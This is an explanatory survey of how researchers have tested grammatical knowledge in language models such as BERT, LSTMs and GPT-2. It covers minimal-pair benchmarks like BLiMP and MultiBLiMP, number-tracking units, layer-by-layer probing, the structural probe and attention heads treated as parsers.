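On Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences, BERT-base was right 97% of the time with either one or four attractors. On the English nonsense sentences it scored 83%. Goldberg had expected a model built on attention to fail. In an earlier study that Marvin and Linzen describe, an attention-only model made three times as many agreement errors as an LSTM. The comparison somewhat favours BERT because it had more training data and could use the words after the verb, and because Goldberg had to drop pairs with verbs missing from BERT's vocabulary, such as *swims*.

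Rogers and colleagues accepted that BERT takes agreement into account when it fills a blank, but pointed out that it is insensitive to malformed input. They thought this might be because its knowledge of syntax is incomplete or, more likely, because its tasks do not require that knowledge.

### BLiMP and SyntaxGym

By 2019 there were many such studies, each covering a few constructions and using its own scoring. *BLiMP*, the "Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs" (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), replaced these separate tests with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, grouped into 12 areas of English grammar. Linguists wrote the sentence templates, and a program filled them from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items.

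To get a human baseline, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people judge five pairs from each set. The majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of the pairs, while individuals agreed 88.6% of the time. The researchers compared models with the individual figure. They rejected two further sets because the majority disagreed with the intended answers too often.

The table gives accuracy in percent for all of BLiMP and for four of its areas. The tested version of GPT-2, OpenAI's successor to GPT, had 774 million parameters.

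| Area, with a correct and an incorrect example | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 67 sets | 61.2 | 69.8 | 81.5 | 88.6 |
| Reflexives: *many girls insulted themselves / herself* | 47.9 | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Subject-verb agreement: *these casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla* | 60.3 | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Negative polarity: *the truck has clearly / ever tipped over* | 45.5 | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
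| Islands: *which bikes is John fixing / which is John fixing bikes* | 57.2 | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 |

Negative polarity items are words such as *ever* and *any*, which normally need a negation or something like it. Islands are parts of a sentence from which a question word can't be moved.

A good average for an area of grammar can hide a failure. Sentences such as *Brett knew what many waiters find* have a gap after *find*, where the object would normally be. The models usually succeeded when the wrong sentence lacked a necessary gap but failed when it had a gap it should not have, so they had not learned a general rule that links *what* to its gap. Scoring only the critical word instead of the full sentence gave broadly similar results on the sets that allow both methods, although some sets differed.

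Warstadt and colleagues thought the amount of training data mattered most. They retrained smaller models on up to 64 million words and extended the trend. For the hardest areas, they estimated that human-like accuracy would take well over $10^{20}$ words, far more than people have written. GPT-2's result casts doubt on this forecast. For islands, the transformer they retrained improved by about 0.4 points with each doubling of the data. At that rate, going from the roughly 100 million words used to train the full version of that transformer to GPT-2's estimated 8 billion should add fewer than 3 points. GPT-2 scored 22 points higher than the full version, though the two models also differed in design and type of training text.

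Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, found that a model's architecture affected its grammar more than the amount of training data did. They tested 20 combinations of architecture and data size on 34 sets of English tests. Their training texts ranged from 1 to 40 million words, so the result does not rule out a large effect of data at GPT-2's scale. Models that predicted the next word better did not necessarily have better grammar, whereas Gulordava and colleagues had found a strong correlation between the two.

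The SyntaxGym benchmark uses Hu and colleagues' tests. It scores only the critical region of a sentence, and a test item usually has more than two versions. For agreement, a model has to prefer *is* after *the author next to the senators* and *are* after *the authors next to the senator*, so a model that always favours the more common verb form fails. The drawback is the benchmark's small size. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 20 to 40 items per pattern, too few to detect small improvements. It also argues that some of the items about gaps are unsuitable for left-to-right models, because neither version is ungrammatical yet at the scored word.

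### The units that store number

Behavioural tests alone do not show how a network gets the right answer. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) looked for the mechanism in Gulordava and colleagues' English LSTM, which has 1,300 units, each with its own memory cell and gates. They repeated the agreement tests while switching off one unit at a time by fixing its activation at zero.

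Removing a single unit consistently brought accuracy down to around chance on the harder sentences in only two cases. Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects. Without it, accuracy on sentences like *the boys near the car greet the guy* fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. Unit 988 mattered only for singular subjects, and removing it lowered accuracy on sentences like *the boy near the cars greets the guy* from 87.2% to 54.2%.

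The LSTM's gates let these units keep the subject's number despite the attractor. At the subject, the input gate opens and the unit stores its number. Between subject and verb, the forget gate is close to 1 and the input gate close to 0, so *cars* does not overwrite the stored value. At the verb, the unit's outgoing weights raise the probability of one set of verb forms and lower that of the other.

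The gates must receive some signal of where the subject's phrase ends. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear model to predict, from all the units, how deep each word is in the sentence's tree, and examined the units with the largest weights. One of these, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb and then drops sharply. It has exceptionally positive connections to the forget gates of both number units and exceptionally negative connections to their input gates, so the number units keep their contents while it is active and can take in something new when its activity turns negative after the verb.

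The network also has ten units that track the number of the latest noun, which is enough for short sentences but misleading when there is an attractor. Even when the network chose the wrong verb, the two long-range units almost always held the correct number, so the short-range units may have caused the error.

This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because switching off the units changes the output and the connections between them fit the explanation. The key findings also held in retrained versions of the network. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) searched for such units in seven language models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, mainly using BLiMP, and found units shared by several kinds of agreement.

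Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, turned SyntaxGym's sentences into a test for interpretability methods. They ran a model on *the author near the senators* and on *the authors near the senators*. Then they replaced one component of the first sentence's internal vector with the same component from the second. If that component carries number, the model should now predict *are*. With $p$ the probabilities before the change and $p'$ those after it, the effect is

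$$\log\left(\frac{p(\textit{is})}{p(\textit{are})} \cdot \frac{p'(\textit{are})}{p'(\textit{is})}\right)$$

An effect of 0 means that the change made no difference. To choose the component to change, a linear probe finds the direction that best separates singular from plural, while distributed alignment search trains a direction so that changing it affects the output as much as possible. Across 29 tasks on the largest model tested, which had 6.9 billion parameters, the average effect was 9.95 for alignment search, 3.42 for the probe and 0.01 for a random direction.

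However, alignment search is so flexible that it can also make a model produce arbitrary answers. After Arora and colleagues corrected for this with a control task, the probe scored 3.79 and alignment search scored 2.48. The directions that probes find can therefore affect a model's behaviour, and the most powerful intervention is not necessarily the most informative.

### Objections to the tests

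A model can pass a pair without having learned any grammar if the correct sentence contains more common word sequences, and it can fail if the incorrect sentence does. One of Marvin and Linzen's pairs is *no students have ever lived here* and *most students have ever lived here*. Their 5-gram model was right on only 6% of such pairs, presumably because *most students* is more common than *no students*. Their LSTM scored 40%, although it seemed to distinguish the sentences once it reached *ever*. Frequency may also explain why the LSTM always got *is* and *are* right in the simplest agreement sentences but was right only 60% of the time on *swims*.

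Researchers usually answered this objection with nonsense sentences and 5-gram baselines. Marvin and Linzen's 5-gram model scored 50%, which is chance level, on agreement across a clause, so local word counts can't explain success there. But an n-gram model with a low average may still solve some pairs. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a multilingual test of polarity items, measured how easily n-gram models could solve its pairs, and this measure predicted the scores of 14 language models better than any other factor it examined. The paper recommends n-gram baselines as standard practice.

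*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticized BLiMP's template-generated sentences for having little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had conceded that their program sometimes produced sentences like *Sam ran around some glaciers*, but argued that both sentences of a pair are equally implausible, so the difference in probability still comes from the grammar. Their argument reasonably addresses the implausible meanings, but not the lack of variety, which makes a thousand sentences from one template less informative than a thousand independent ones.

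Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, objected to the choice of verbs. Suppose that after *the keys to the cabinet* a model gives *are* 0.6, *is* 0.1, *exist* 0.1 and *exists* 0.2. A test that only uses *be* gives the model full marks. Newman and colleagues separated two questions that this score mixes up. One is whether the model can inflect any verb correctly. For this they averaged the usual pass-or-fail score over a large set of verbs, which gives 0.5 in the example. The other is whether text generated by the model will be correct:

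$$\frac{\sum_{v} P(v_+ \mid c)}{\sum_{v} \big[P(v_+ \mid c) + P(v_- \mid c)\big]}$$

Here $c$ is the beginning of the sentence (for BERT, the whole sentence except the verb), and $v_+$ and $v_-$ are the correct and incorrect forms of the verb $v$. The result in the example is 0.7.

On BLiMP's agreement sentences, BERT-large scored 0.90 on the usual test. With 980 verbs, it scored 0.73 on the first measure and 0.81 on the second. On sentences like *the bankers knew the officer smiles*, it scored 0.89 on the usual test, 0.67 on the first measure and 0.92 on the second. BERT usually inflected verbs correctly when it considered them likely, but did much worse on unlikely ones. The usual tests were therefore a better guide to what BERT would write than to how general its knowledge was, which they overstated.

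Researchers can also ask a chatbot which sentence is grammatical. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that this generally worked less well than comparing probabilities. A correct answer depends on interpreting the question and reporting a judgement as well as on knowledge of grammar, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the knowledge is missing. The advantage of probabilities may not last, since *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) cites a newer study by Song and colleagues in which asking worked better for larger models.

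### Do the English tests still separate models?

Jumelet and colleagues built MultiBLiMP from treebanks instead of templates. It has 128,321 pairs in 101 languages, all testing agreement between a subject and a verb or participle. Their program creates the wrong sentence in each pair by changing the form of one word, but the changed sentence is sometimes also acceptable. In Turkish, for example, a plural subject can take a singular verb, and does so about 84% of the time when the subject comes first. The program therefore uses the treebanks to check how strictly each language follows an agreement rule, and discards pairs where the changed form is acceptable.

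They tested 42 language models, the newest from 2025. The table gives accuracies in percent for five of them. "Common" languages are the most frequent 10% in web text, and "rare" languages are the least frequent 60%.

| Model | Parameters | English | Common languages | Rare languages | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, base | 32 billion | 99.5 | 92.5 | 74.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama3, base | 8 billion | 99.4 | 96.2 | 77.2 | 86.9 |
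| Llama3, base | 70 billion | 99.0 | 97.8 | 81.1 | 90.2 |
| Gemma3, base | 27 billion | 98.6 | 98.0 | 78.3 | 90.2 |
| Gemma3, chat | 27 billion | 96.0 | 94.4 | 73.1 | 85.8 |

English agreement tests no longer usefully distinguish large models. The model with the best English score has the lowest overall score of the base models in the table, and the smaller Llama3 beats the larger one in English. The English model from Goldfish, a collection of small models each trained on a single language, has only 125 million parameters but scores 96.4%, slightly above the Gemma3 chat model. On the 70 languages that Goldfish covers, its models average 93.8%, compared with 93.2% for Gemma3's base version. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that such targeted models may serve speakers of rare languages better than a giant model that includes their language.

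Attractors still reduce the models' confidence in the right form, but the distance between subject and verb no longer does. Further training as a chatbot lowers accuracy overall.

The full English BLiMP, which covers much more than agreement, remains useful for small models. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) uses it to compare models trained on limited text, and notes that their scores are not high compared with those of large language models. The standard test is harder to run on the strongest commercial models because it needs their probabilities, and Hu and Levy warned in 2023 that companies were restricting access to these probabilities.

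Much of the newer work is in languages other than English. *TatBLiMP* (2026), a test for Tatar, cites earlier ones for Turkish, Chinese, Japanese, Dutch and Russian. *BLiMP-RO* added Romanian in November 2026, with 493 validated pairs. Some of these tests contain harder material than MultiBLiMP, which *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls "fairly simple". That paper cites Japanese constructions with long-range dependencies, on which models in a 2023 study scored as low as 17%, far below chance.

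## Probing BERT layer by layer, 2018 to 2022

BERT does well on agreement tests, but its scores don't show which layers identify the subject or what else those layers encode. From late 2018, researchers studied these questions by probing BERT's layers and comparing the results. Much of BERTology consists of such comparisons.

### Edge probing

Most earlier probes predicted a property of a single word or a whole sentence. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, also tested relations between parts of a sentence. They put eight standard kinds of annotation into one format, edge probing, in which the probe labels either one span of words or the relation between two. For *Atmosphere is always fun*, the probe gets the vectors for *Atmosphere* and *fun* and should predict that the first is the subject of the second.

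The probe reduces each span to a weighted average of its vectors. A small multilayer network then separately estimates the probability that each possible label applies. The probe receives only the vectors within the spans, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence comes from the model's representations. As a baseline, Tenney and colleagues trained the same probe on each model's context-free word vectors. The table gives F1 scores, with BERT-large's context-free vectors in the "words alone" column.

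| Task: the probe labels... | Words alone | ELMo | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| a word's part of speech | 88.1 | 96.7 | 96.9 |
| the type of a phrase | 69.0 | 84.6 | 87.0 |
| the dependency between two words | 80.2 | 93.9 | 95.4 |
| the type of a named entity | 91.8 | 95.6 | 96.5 |
| semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 76.5 | 90.1 | 92.3 |
| coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing) | 75.7 | 84.0 | 91.4 |
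| finer properties of roles, such as awareness | 81.6 | 83.1 | 84.1 |
| relations such as cause and effect | 56.2 | 77.8 | 82.4 |

Tenney and colleagues concluded that context mainly improves the encoding of syntax. The large gain on relations seems to contradict this, but many of those examples contain a word such as *caused* that reveals the relation. Giving the baseline information about which words were in the sentence recovered more than 70% of ELMo's gain. The conclusion fits ELMo better than BERT-large. ELMo improved on its own context-free vectors by 13.6 points on dependencies and 8.7 on coreference, while BERT-large improved on its own by about 15 on each.

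Much of what ELMo added was local. A probe that combined the context-free vectors of a word and its two neighbours on each side closed 79% of the performance gap between using the word vectors alone and using ELMo. But ELMo also encoded some longer-range relations, since its F1 on dependencies was only 7 points lower for words separated by eight others than for adjacent words.

For both BERT and GPT, a learned mixture of all the layers outperformed the top layer joined to the context-free vectors by 1 to 3 points on average. Tenney and colleagues inferred that the most relevant information was in the intermediate layers.

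### Which layers transfer best

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, used linear probes to test each layer separately on seventeen tasks. They called a layer transferable if its vectors did well across these tasks. ELMo's first LSTM layer was consistently the most transferable. Transformers had no single best layer, but the best one for a given task was usually near the middle.

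Liu and colleagues suspected that a layer that specializes in predicting words has less room for other information, because its vectors have a fixed size. They froze several versions of ELMo and trained a new output stage on each layer to predict the neighbouring words. The layers that predicted words best did worse on the linguistic tasks. In the LSTM versions, prediction improved towards the top layer, whereas in a transformer version it varied across the middle layers. They did not run this test on BERT, so this trade-off is only a plausible explanation for the results from BERT's middle layers.

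On the ten tasks with earlier published results, linear probes on BERT-large's best layers averaged 85.1, compared with 59.9 for GloVe's fixed vectors and 83.4 for the best specialized systems without pre-training. The probes did worse than those systems at finding named entities, scoring 84.4 compared with 91.4.

Liu and colleagues tested whether low scores came from missing information or from a weak probe by comparing two stronger probes of about the same size on ELMo's vectors. One had a hidden layer but still received one word at a time, while the other had a small LSTM, which could use information from other words. On detecting grammatical errors, the linear probe scored 29.4, the hidden-layer probe 47.5 and the LSTM probe 48.9, so the word's own vector contained most of the useful information, but the linear probe couldn't extract it. On naming the phrase three levels above a word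 in the parse tree, the scores were 67.5, 78.8 and 85.0, in the same order. The LSTM's extra gain suggests that the word's own vector lacked some of the information this task required.

### The pipeline claim

A classical NLP pipeline tags parts of speech, parses the sentence, assigns semantic roles and then resolves coreference, with each program building on the output of earlier ones. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) reported a similar order in BERT's layers, using the eight edge-probing tasks and two ways of assigning each task a position.

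The first is the centre of gravity. For each task, a probe learns its own mixture of all the layers, as in ELMo, with weights $s_0, \dots, s_L$ that add up to 1. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

$$E_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell$$

The second is the expected layer. Here the researcher trains a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If $S(\ell)$ is the score of the probe that can use layers 0 to $\ell$, then

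$$E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}, \qquad \Delta_\ell = S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)$$

Suppose a network has three layers above the word vectors, and a probe learns the weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 for layers 0 to 3. The centre of gravity is 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9. If the series of probes scores 70, 85, 89 and 90, the gains are 15, 4 and 1, and the expected layer is (1 × 15 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 1) / 20 = 1.3. The measures differ because the first depends on which layers a probe weights most when it can use them all, and the second on how early the score rises as layers are added.

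Tenney, Das and Pavlick found that part-of-speech information came first in BERT's layers, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. They could locate syntax in particular layers, but information about meaning was spread across the whole network. For some difficult examples, the probes were wrong when they used only the lower layers and right when higher layers were added.

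Even if linguistic information appeared across BERT's layers in perfect order, that wouldn't be enough to show that BERT works as a pipeline. In a pipeline, the parser uses the tagger's output, but these measures don't test whether BERT's later layers use what its earlier layers encode. Liu and colleagues offered an explanation that doesn't require a pipeline: higher layers encode some information about meaning because it happens to be useful for predicting words.

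### The structural probe

An edge probe is given the correct spans, so it doesn't test whether the vectors contain the parse tree. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced a probe for whole trees. In a dependency tree, the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt's article *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the sentence *The chef who went to the store was out of food*. The words *store* and *was* are adjacent in the sentence but four links apart in the tree, while *chef* and *was* are one link apart. The distances determine the tree, since linking every pair of words at distance 1 reconstructs it.

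Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis was that these distances are present in the geometry of the vectors, after a linear map $B$ that is the same for all sentences:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^{T}\big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

The left side is the squared distance between words $i$ and $j$ once $B$ has transformed their vectors. $B$ is the whole probe. With $d_T$ the distance in the annotated tree and $|s|$ the number of words in sentence $s$, training looks for

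$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \,\Big|$$

In *the old dogs sleep*, *the* and *old* both depend on *dogs*, and *dogs* depends on *sleep*. Suppose the network's vectors are (1, 0, 0, 5) for *the*, (0, 1, 0, 2) for *old*, (0, 0, 0, 9) for *dogs* and (0, 0, 1.2, 4) for *sleep*. The fourth number represents something unrelated to syntax, and the best $B$ drops it.

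| Pair | Distance in the tree | Squared distance before $B$ | Squared distance after $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| the, old | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| the, dogs | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| the, sleep | 2 | 3.44 | 2.44 |
| old, dogs | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| old, sleep | 2 | 6.44 | 2.44 |
| dogs, sleep | 1 | 26.44 | 1.44 |

The errors after $B$ add up to 1.32. The formula counts each pair twice and divides by 4², so this sentence contributes 0.165 to the total. To get a tree from the distances, Hewitt and Manning computed the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. After $B$, all three links are correct, although the distances to *sleep* are too large. Before $B$, only the link between *the* and *dogs* is correct.

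Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice, and the example suggests why. With ordinary distances, *the*, *old* and *sleep* would each have to be 1 away from *dogs* and 2 away from one another. Any two of them would have to be on opposite sides of *dogs*, which is impossible for three points. Squared distances can match all of these values if the three words lie in perpendicular directions from *dogs*.

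A second probe of the same kind trains $B$ so that the squared length of a word's transformed vector matches the word's depth in the tree. The word with the smallest value should be the root. The next table gives percentage scores on the Penn Treebank. The score for links ignores their direction and labels.

| Representation | Correct links | Correct root |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
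| ELMo's context-free vectors | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Averages of those vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| An LSTM with random weights on top of those vectors | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

The random LSTM is the most informative baseline because it mixes information across the sentence without having learned any English. BERT-large's lead of almost 23 points over it must therefore come mostly from training. The relevant part of the space is also small. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 numbers, but letting $B$ produce more than 64 or 128 brought no further gain.

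*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compared the structural probe with a simple parser that had the same number and arrangement of parameters but a standard training objective. The parser found more correct links in seven of nine languages, leading by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe did better on a second measure, the correlation between predicted and true distances. Hewitt and Manning had expected stronger probes to find more links, because their probe tests only whether the distances are in the geometry. The parser's lead doesn't refute their hypothesis, but it makes their probe's 82.5% a poor estimate of how much syntax can be extracted from BERT. Later tests with nonsense words suggested that a syntactic probe's score may depend partly on familiar vocabulary.

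### Agreement and contradictions in BERTology

Rogers and colleagues, whose survey grew from over 40 studies to over 150, found that studies agreed most about which layers encode syntax. Tree depth was easiest to recover from layers 6 to 9 of BERT-base and 14 to 19 of BERT-large, and Goldberg's subject-verb agreement scores were best around layers 8 and 9. Information about word order decreased around layer 4 of BERT-base, while information about hierarchical structure increased. The final layers were the most specialized for the training task and changed most during fine-tuning.

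Fewer studies examined meaning than syntax. BERT's predictions reflected some knowledge of semantic roles. It ranked "waiter" above "chef" and "chef" above "robin" as the object of "tip." It represented numbers poorly, partly because its tokenizer can split similar numbers into very different pieces. In one coreference task, replacing the names in the text changed 85% of BERT's predictions. Probes for named entities nonetheless scored high, which suggests that BERT encodes an entity's type but doesn't rely on it consistently.

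Researchers tested world knowledge mainly by having BERT fill blanks such as *Cats like to chase ___*. BERT rivalled systems built on databases of facts for some types of fact, but it was much worse at combining facts. It could fill in that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but could not infer that houses are bigger than people. Some of its apparent knowledge reflected stereotypes. For example, it predicted that a person with an Italian-sounding name was Italian even when this was wrong.

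The studies gave different locations for the simplest grammatical information. Tenney, Das and Pavlick placed parts of speech early in the network, while Liu and colleagues got their best part-of-speech results from middle layers. Rogers and colleagues pointed out that the studies used different sets of tasks. The studies also used different measures, so the two results are compatible. A middle layer can be the best one on its own even if a probe with access to the first few layers scores almost as well, which makes the expected layer low.

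Other conflicts came from the choice of method. RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, did worse than BERT with one way of extracting trees and better with another. Wu and colleagues measured how much each word affected BERT's prediction of the others, without training a probe. They found some syntactic structure, but it did not closely match linguists' annotations. A structural probe can't reveal this mismatch because it is trained to reproduce the annotated trees.

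### Re-testing the pipeline

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the pipeline claim statistically. They began with another influential study, by Jawahar and colleagues (2019), which ran Conneau and colleagues' ten probing tasks on BERT-base and concluded that surface information is in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Niu and colleagues compared each task's best layer with this order using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. τ was 0.596 for all ten tasks, but only 0.269 without the two surface tasks. The best layers were 6, 7 and 9 for the syntactic tasks and 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12 for the semantic ones.

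Choosing a best layer can also exaggerate tiny differences. On the tense task, accuracy differed by only 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11. The re-test has a weakness too, because three of the five "semantic" tasks concern tense and grammatical number. Niu and colleagues agreed with a reviewer that these are arguably syntax or morphology. Jawahar and colleagues' evidence for separate levels is therefore weak, but the same tasks can't rule such levels out.

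Across the eight edge-probing tasks, the pipeline order correlated weakly with the centre of gravity ($r = 0.319$, $p = 0.44$) but very strongly with the expected layer ($r = 0.933$, $p = 0.0005$). Niu and colleagues nevertheless considered the expected layer uninterpretable, because the gains on the most semantic tasks were not concentrated in any particular layers.

If a task's score rises equally at each of BERT-large's 24 layers, its expected layer is 12.5, even though nothing special happens halfway up. A task whose gains all come at layer 2 has an expected layer of 2. The measure ranks the first task as "later", when the real difference is that its gains are more spread out. In the data, a measure of how unevenly the gains were distributed correlated with the pipeline order almost as strongly as the expected layer did ($r = -0.869$). Every task's largest gain came in the first four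 layers, and for six of the eight tasks it came in the first. Niu and colleagues called the pipeline claim "at best, inconclusive", since the results fit equally well with all kinds of information being present in parallel throughout the network.

Their own probe, GridLoc, learns weights over word positions as well as layers, and these weights can differ between sentences. They ran it on the ten sentence tasks with 20 random starting points. It again separated surface tasks from the rest but did not separate syntax tasks from meaning tasks, with τ at 0.503 for all tasks and 0.134 without the surface ones. The layer it emphasized varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of 2.4 layers on the tense task, and also between starting points. The words it emphasized were much more stable. For tense, it concentrated its weight on the verb, or on the word piece with the verb's ending, in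 nearly every layer.

When predicting the depth of a parse tree, GridLoc gave large weights to prepositions around layer 3 and to nouns around layer 7. If BERT worked as a pipeline, it would process both in the same tagging stage. GridLoc relies on the disputed assumption that a large weight indicates importance, so these results are better evidence that layer preferences are unstable than of where BERT encodes information.

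*Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) pointed out that tasks also differ in how much context they require. In Tenney and colleagues' results, a window of two words on each side was enough for 80 to 90% of ELMo's performance on dependencies, parts of speech and the main semantic roles, but fell further short on coreference. An order from tagging to coreference could therefore partly reflect a progression from short to long context.

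### Newer layer-by-layer studies

*Derivational Probing* (2025) combined the structural probe with the expected layer to find out at which layers BERT assembles parts of a syntax tree. In 50,000 simple Wikipedia sentences, the links inside short phrases, such as the subject, had lower expected layers than those between the main verb and its direct dependents. The pattern held for BERT-base and BERT-large, which suggests that BERT builds syntax trees from the bottom up. The result depends on the measure that Niu and colleagues criticized. The paper also relates the timing to agreement errors, but BERT-base made only 16 errors on the 1,000 test items.

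*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) classifies tokens by the geometry of their representations, without training a probe. In early layers, a token's geometric type correlates with its syntactic type at up to 0.8, and function words overwhelmingly tend to be "repelling magnets". The pattern also appears in GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama. The paper connects this pattern to the pipeline, but its evidence is much stronger for syntax in the early layers than for meaning in the late ones, where it reports only hints.

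*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, from BERT-base to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in six languages. The probes predicted a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its dictionary form, such as *walk* for *walked*. In English, linear probes were about 90 to 100% accurate on inflection at every layer. Accuracy on the dictionary form started at 80 to 100% and fell with depth, most steeply in BERT and similar models. In Turkish, it fell from 95% to 25% on average across the models tested.

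To check for memorization, Li and Subramani subtracted each probe's accuracy on random labels from its accuracy on the real ones. This left 40 to 60 points for inflection but almost nothing for the dictionary form, so the high early-layer scores for dictionary forms may mostly reflect memorized words. The two tasks are also unequal because there are far more dictionary forms than inflections to choose from. The study extends layerwise probing to recent models but doesn't test the later stages of the supposed pipeline, such as semantic roles and coreference.

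Li and Subramani also changed the vectors by adding the average difference between *-ing* and past-tense forms to the vector for a word such as *jumped*. In most models, a moderate change was enough to switch the probe's label. But they judged the result with their own probe, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model would go on to write *jumping*. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared probing with behaviour directly and found that syntactic probes fail to explain how well models do on targeted grammar tests.

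## What BERT's attention heads do, 2019 to 2020

Attention weights let researchers look for grammar in BERT without training a probe. For every sentence, each of BERT-base's 144 attention heads produces a grid of weights from each token to every token. In 2019, several groups compared these grids with annotated sentences, and others removed heads to find out how many a transformer needs.

### One head as a parser

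In *What Does BERT Look At?*, a 2019 BlackboxNLP workshop paper, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues treated each head as a ready-made parser. For each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction, then checked in the Penn Treebank whether the two words stand in a given relation. If, in *the dog chased a red ball*, a head's weights from *ball* are 0.6 to *chased* and 0.1 to each of the other four words, the prediction is *chased*, which is correct because *ball* is its object. Clark and colleagues ignored attention to BERT's separators and start marker. For words that BERT splits into pieces, they added up the weights going to the pieces and averaged the weights coming from them.

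Word order alone makes some relations easy to guess, so they compared each head with a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance. For direct objects, the best distance was two words to the left, which finds the verb in *chased a ball* but not in *chased a red ball*. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the best head for each relation. Head 8-10 is the tenth head in layer 8.

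| Relation | Best head | Accuracy | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| determiner (*the* in *the dog*) | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| direct object (*ball* in *chased a ball*) | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| passive auxiliary (*was* in *was sold*) | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| possessive (*her* in *her book*) | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| object of a preposition (*town* in *in the town*) | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| noun modifying a noun (*stock* in *stock market*) | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
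| subject (*dogs* in *dogs sleep*) | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| all relations together | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Some heads are far better than the baseline, but the best head for nouns that modify nouns is no better than always choosing the next word. Clark and colleagues scored possessives slightly leniently. In phrases like *the company's shares*, the treebank links *company* to *shares*, but they also accepted head 7-6's link from *'s* to *shares*.

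They also tested coreference, where the right answer is usually further away. Head 5-4 picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest mention was right 27% of the time, choosing the nearest one with the same main word was right 52% of the time, and a simple rule-based system was right 69% of the time. The head's lead over word matching was largest for phrases that are neither names nor pronouns (58% compared with 40%), perhaps because it can match synonyms.

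### Why no head recovers a whole tree

*Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) ran a similar test on the 384 heads in each of BERT-large and RoBERTa. BERT's best heads found 86.4% of direct objects and 60.7% of subjects, compared with about 40% for a positional baseline on each. For adjectives and adverbs, the lead was only about 5 points. The best head of a BERT-large with random weights found only 12.9% of objects, which suggests that BERT's high score on objects wasn't just luck from picking the best of many heads.

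Htut and colleagues also extracted complete trees. They treated a head's weights as the strengths of links between words and computed the spanning tree with the largest total weight. The trees were barely better than a baseline that links each word to its neighbour, even though the method, unlike the baseline, was given the correct root. They concluded that BERT has specialist heads but no head that parses whole sentences.

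A tree needs many kinds of relation, and a head that finds objects well is of little use for the other words. If BERT's syntax is distributed across heads, combining them should help. Clark and colleagues tested this with a probe that learns two weights per head:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{144} \big(w_k\, \alpha^k_{ij} + u_k\, \alpha^k_{ji}\big)\Big)$$

Here $p(i \mid j)$ is the probability that word $j$ depends on word $i$, and $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is head $k$'s attention weight from $i$ to $j$. The probe chose the right word 61% of the time. A second version used the two words' GloVe vectors to set each head's influence, so it could give head 8-11 more influence for *the* and *cat*, and it reached 77%. A small network with the GloVe vectors and the distance between the words, but no attention, scored 58%, so BERT's attention adds syntactic information. Unlike the single-head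 test, the probe requires training on the treebank.

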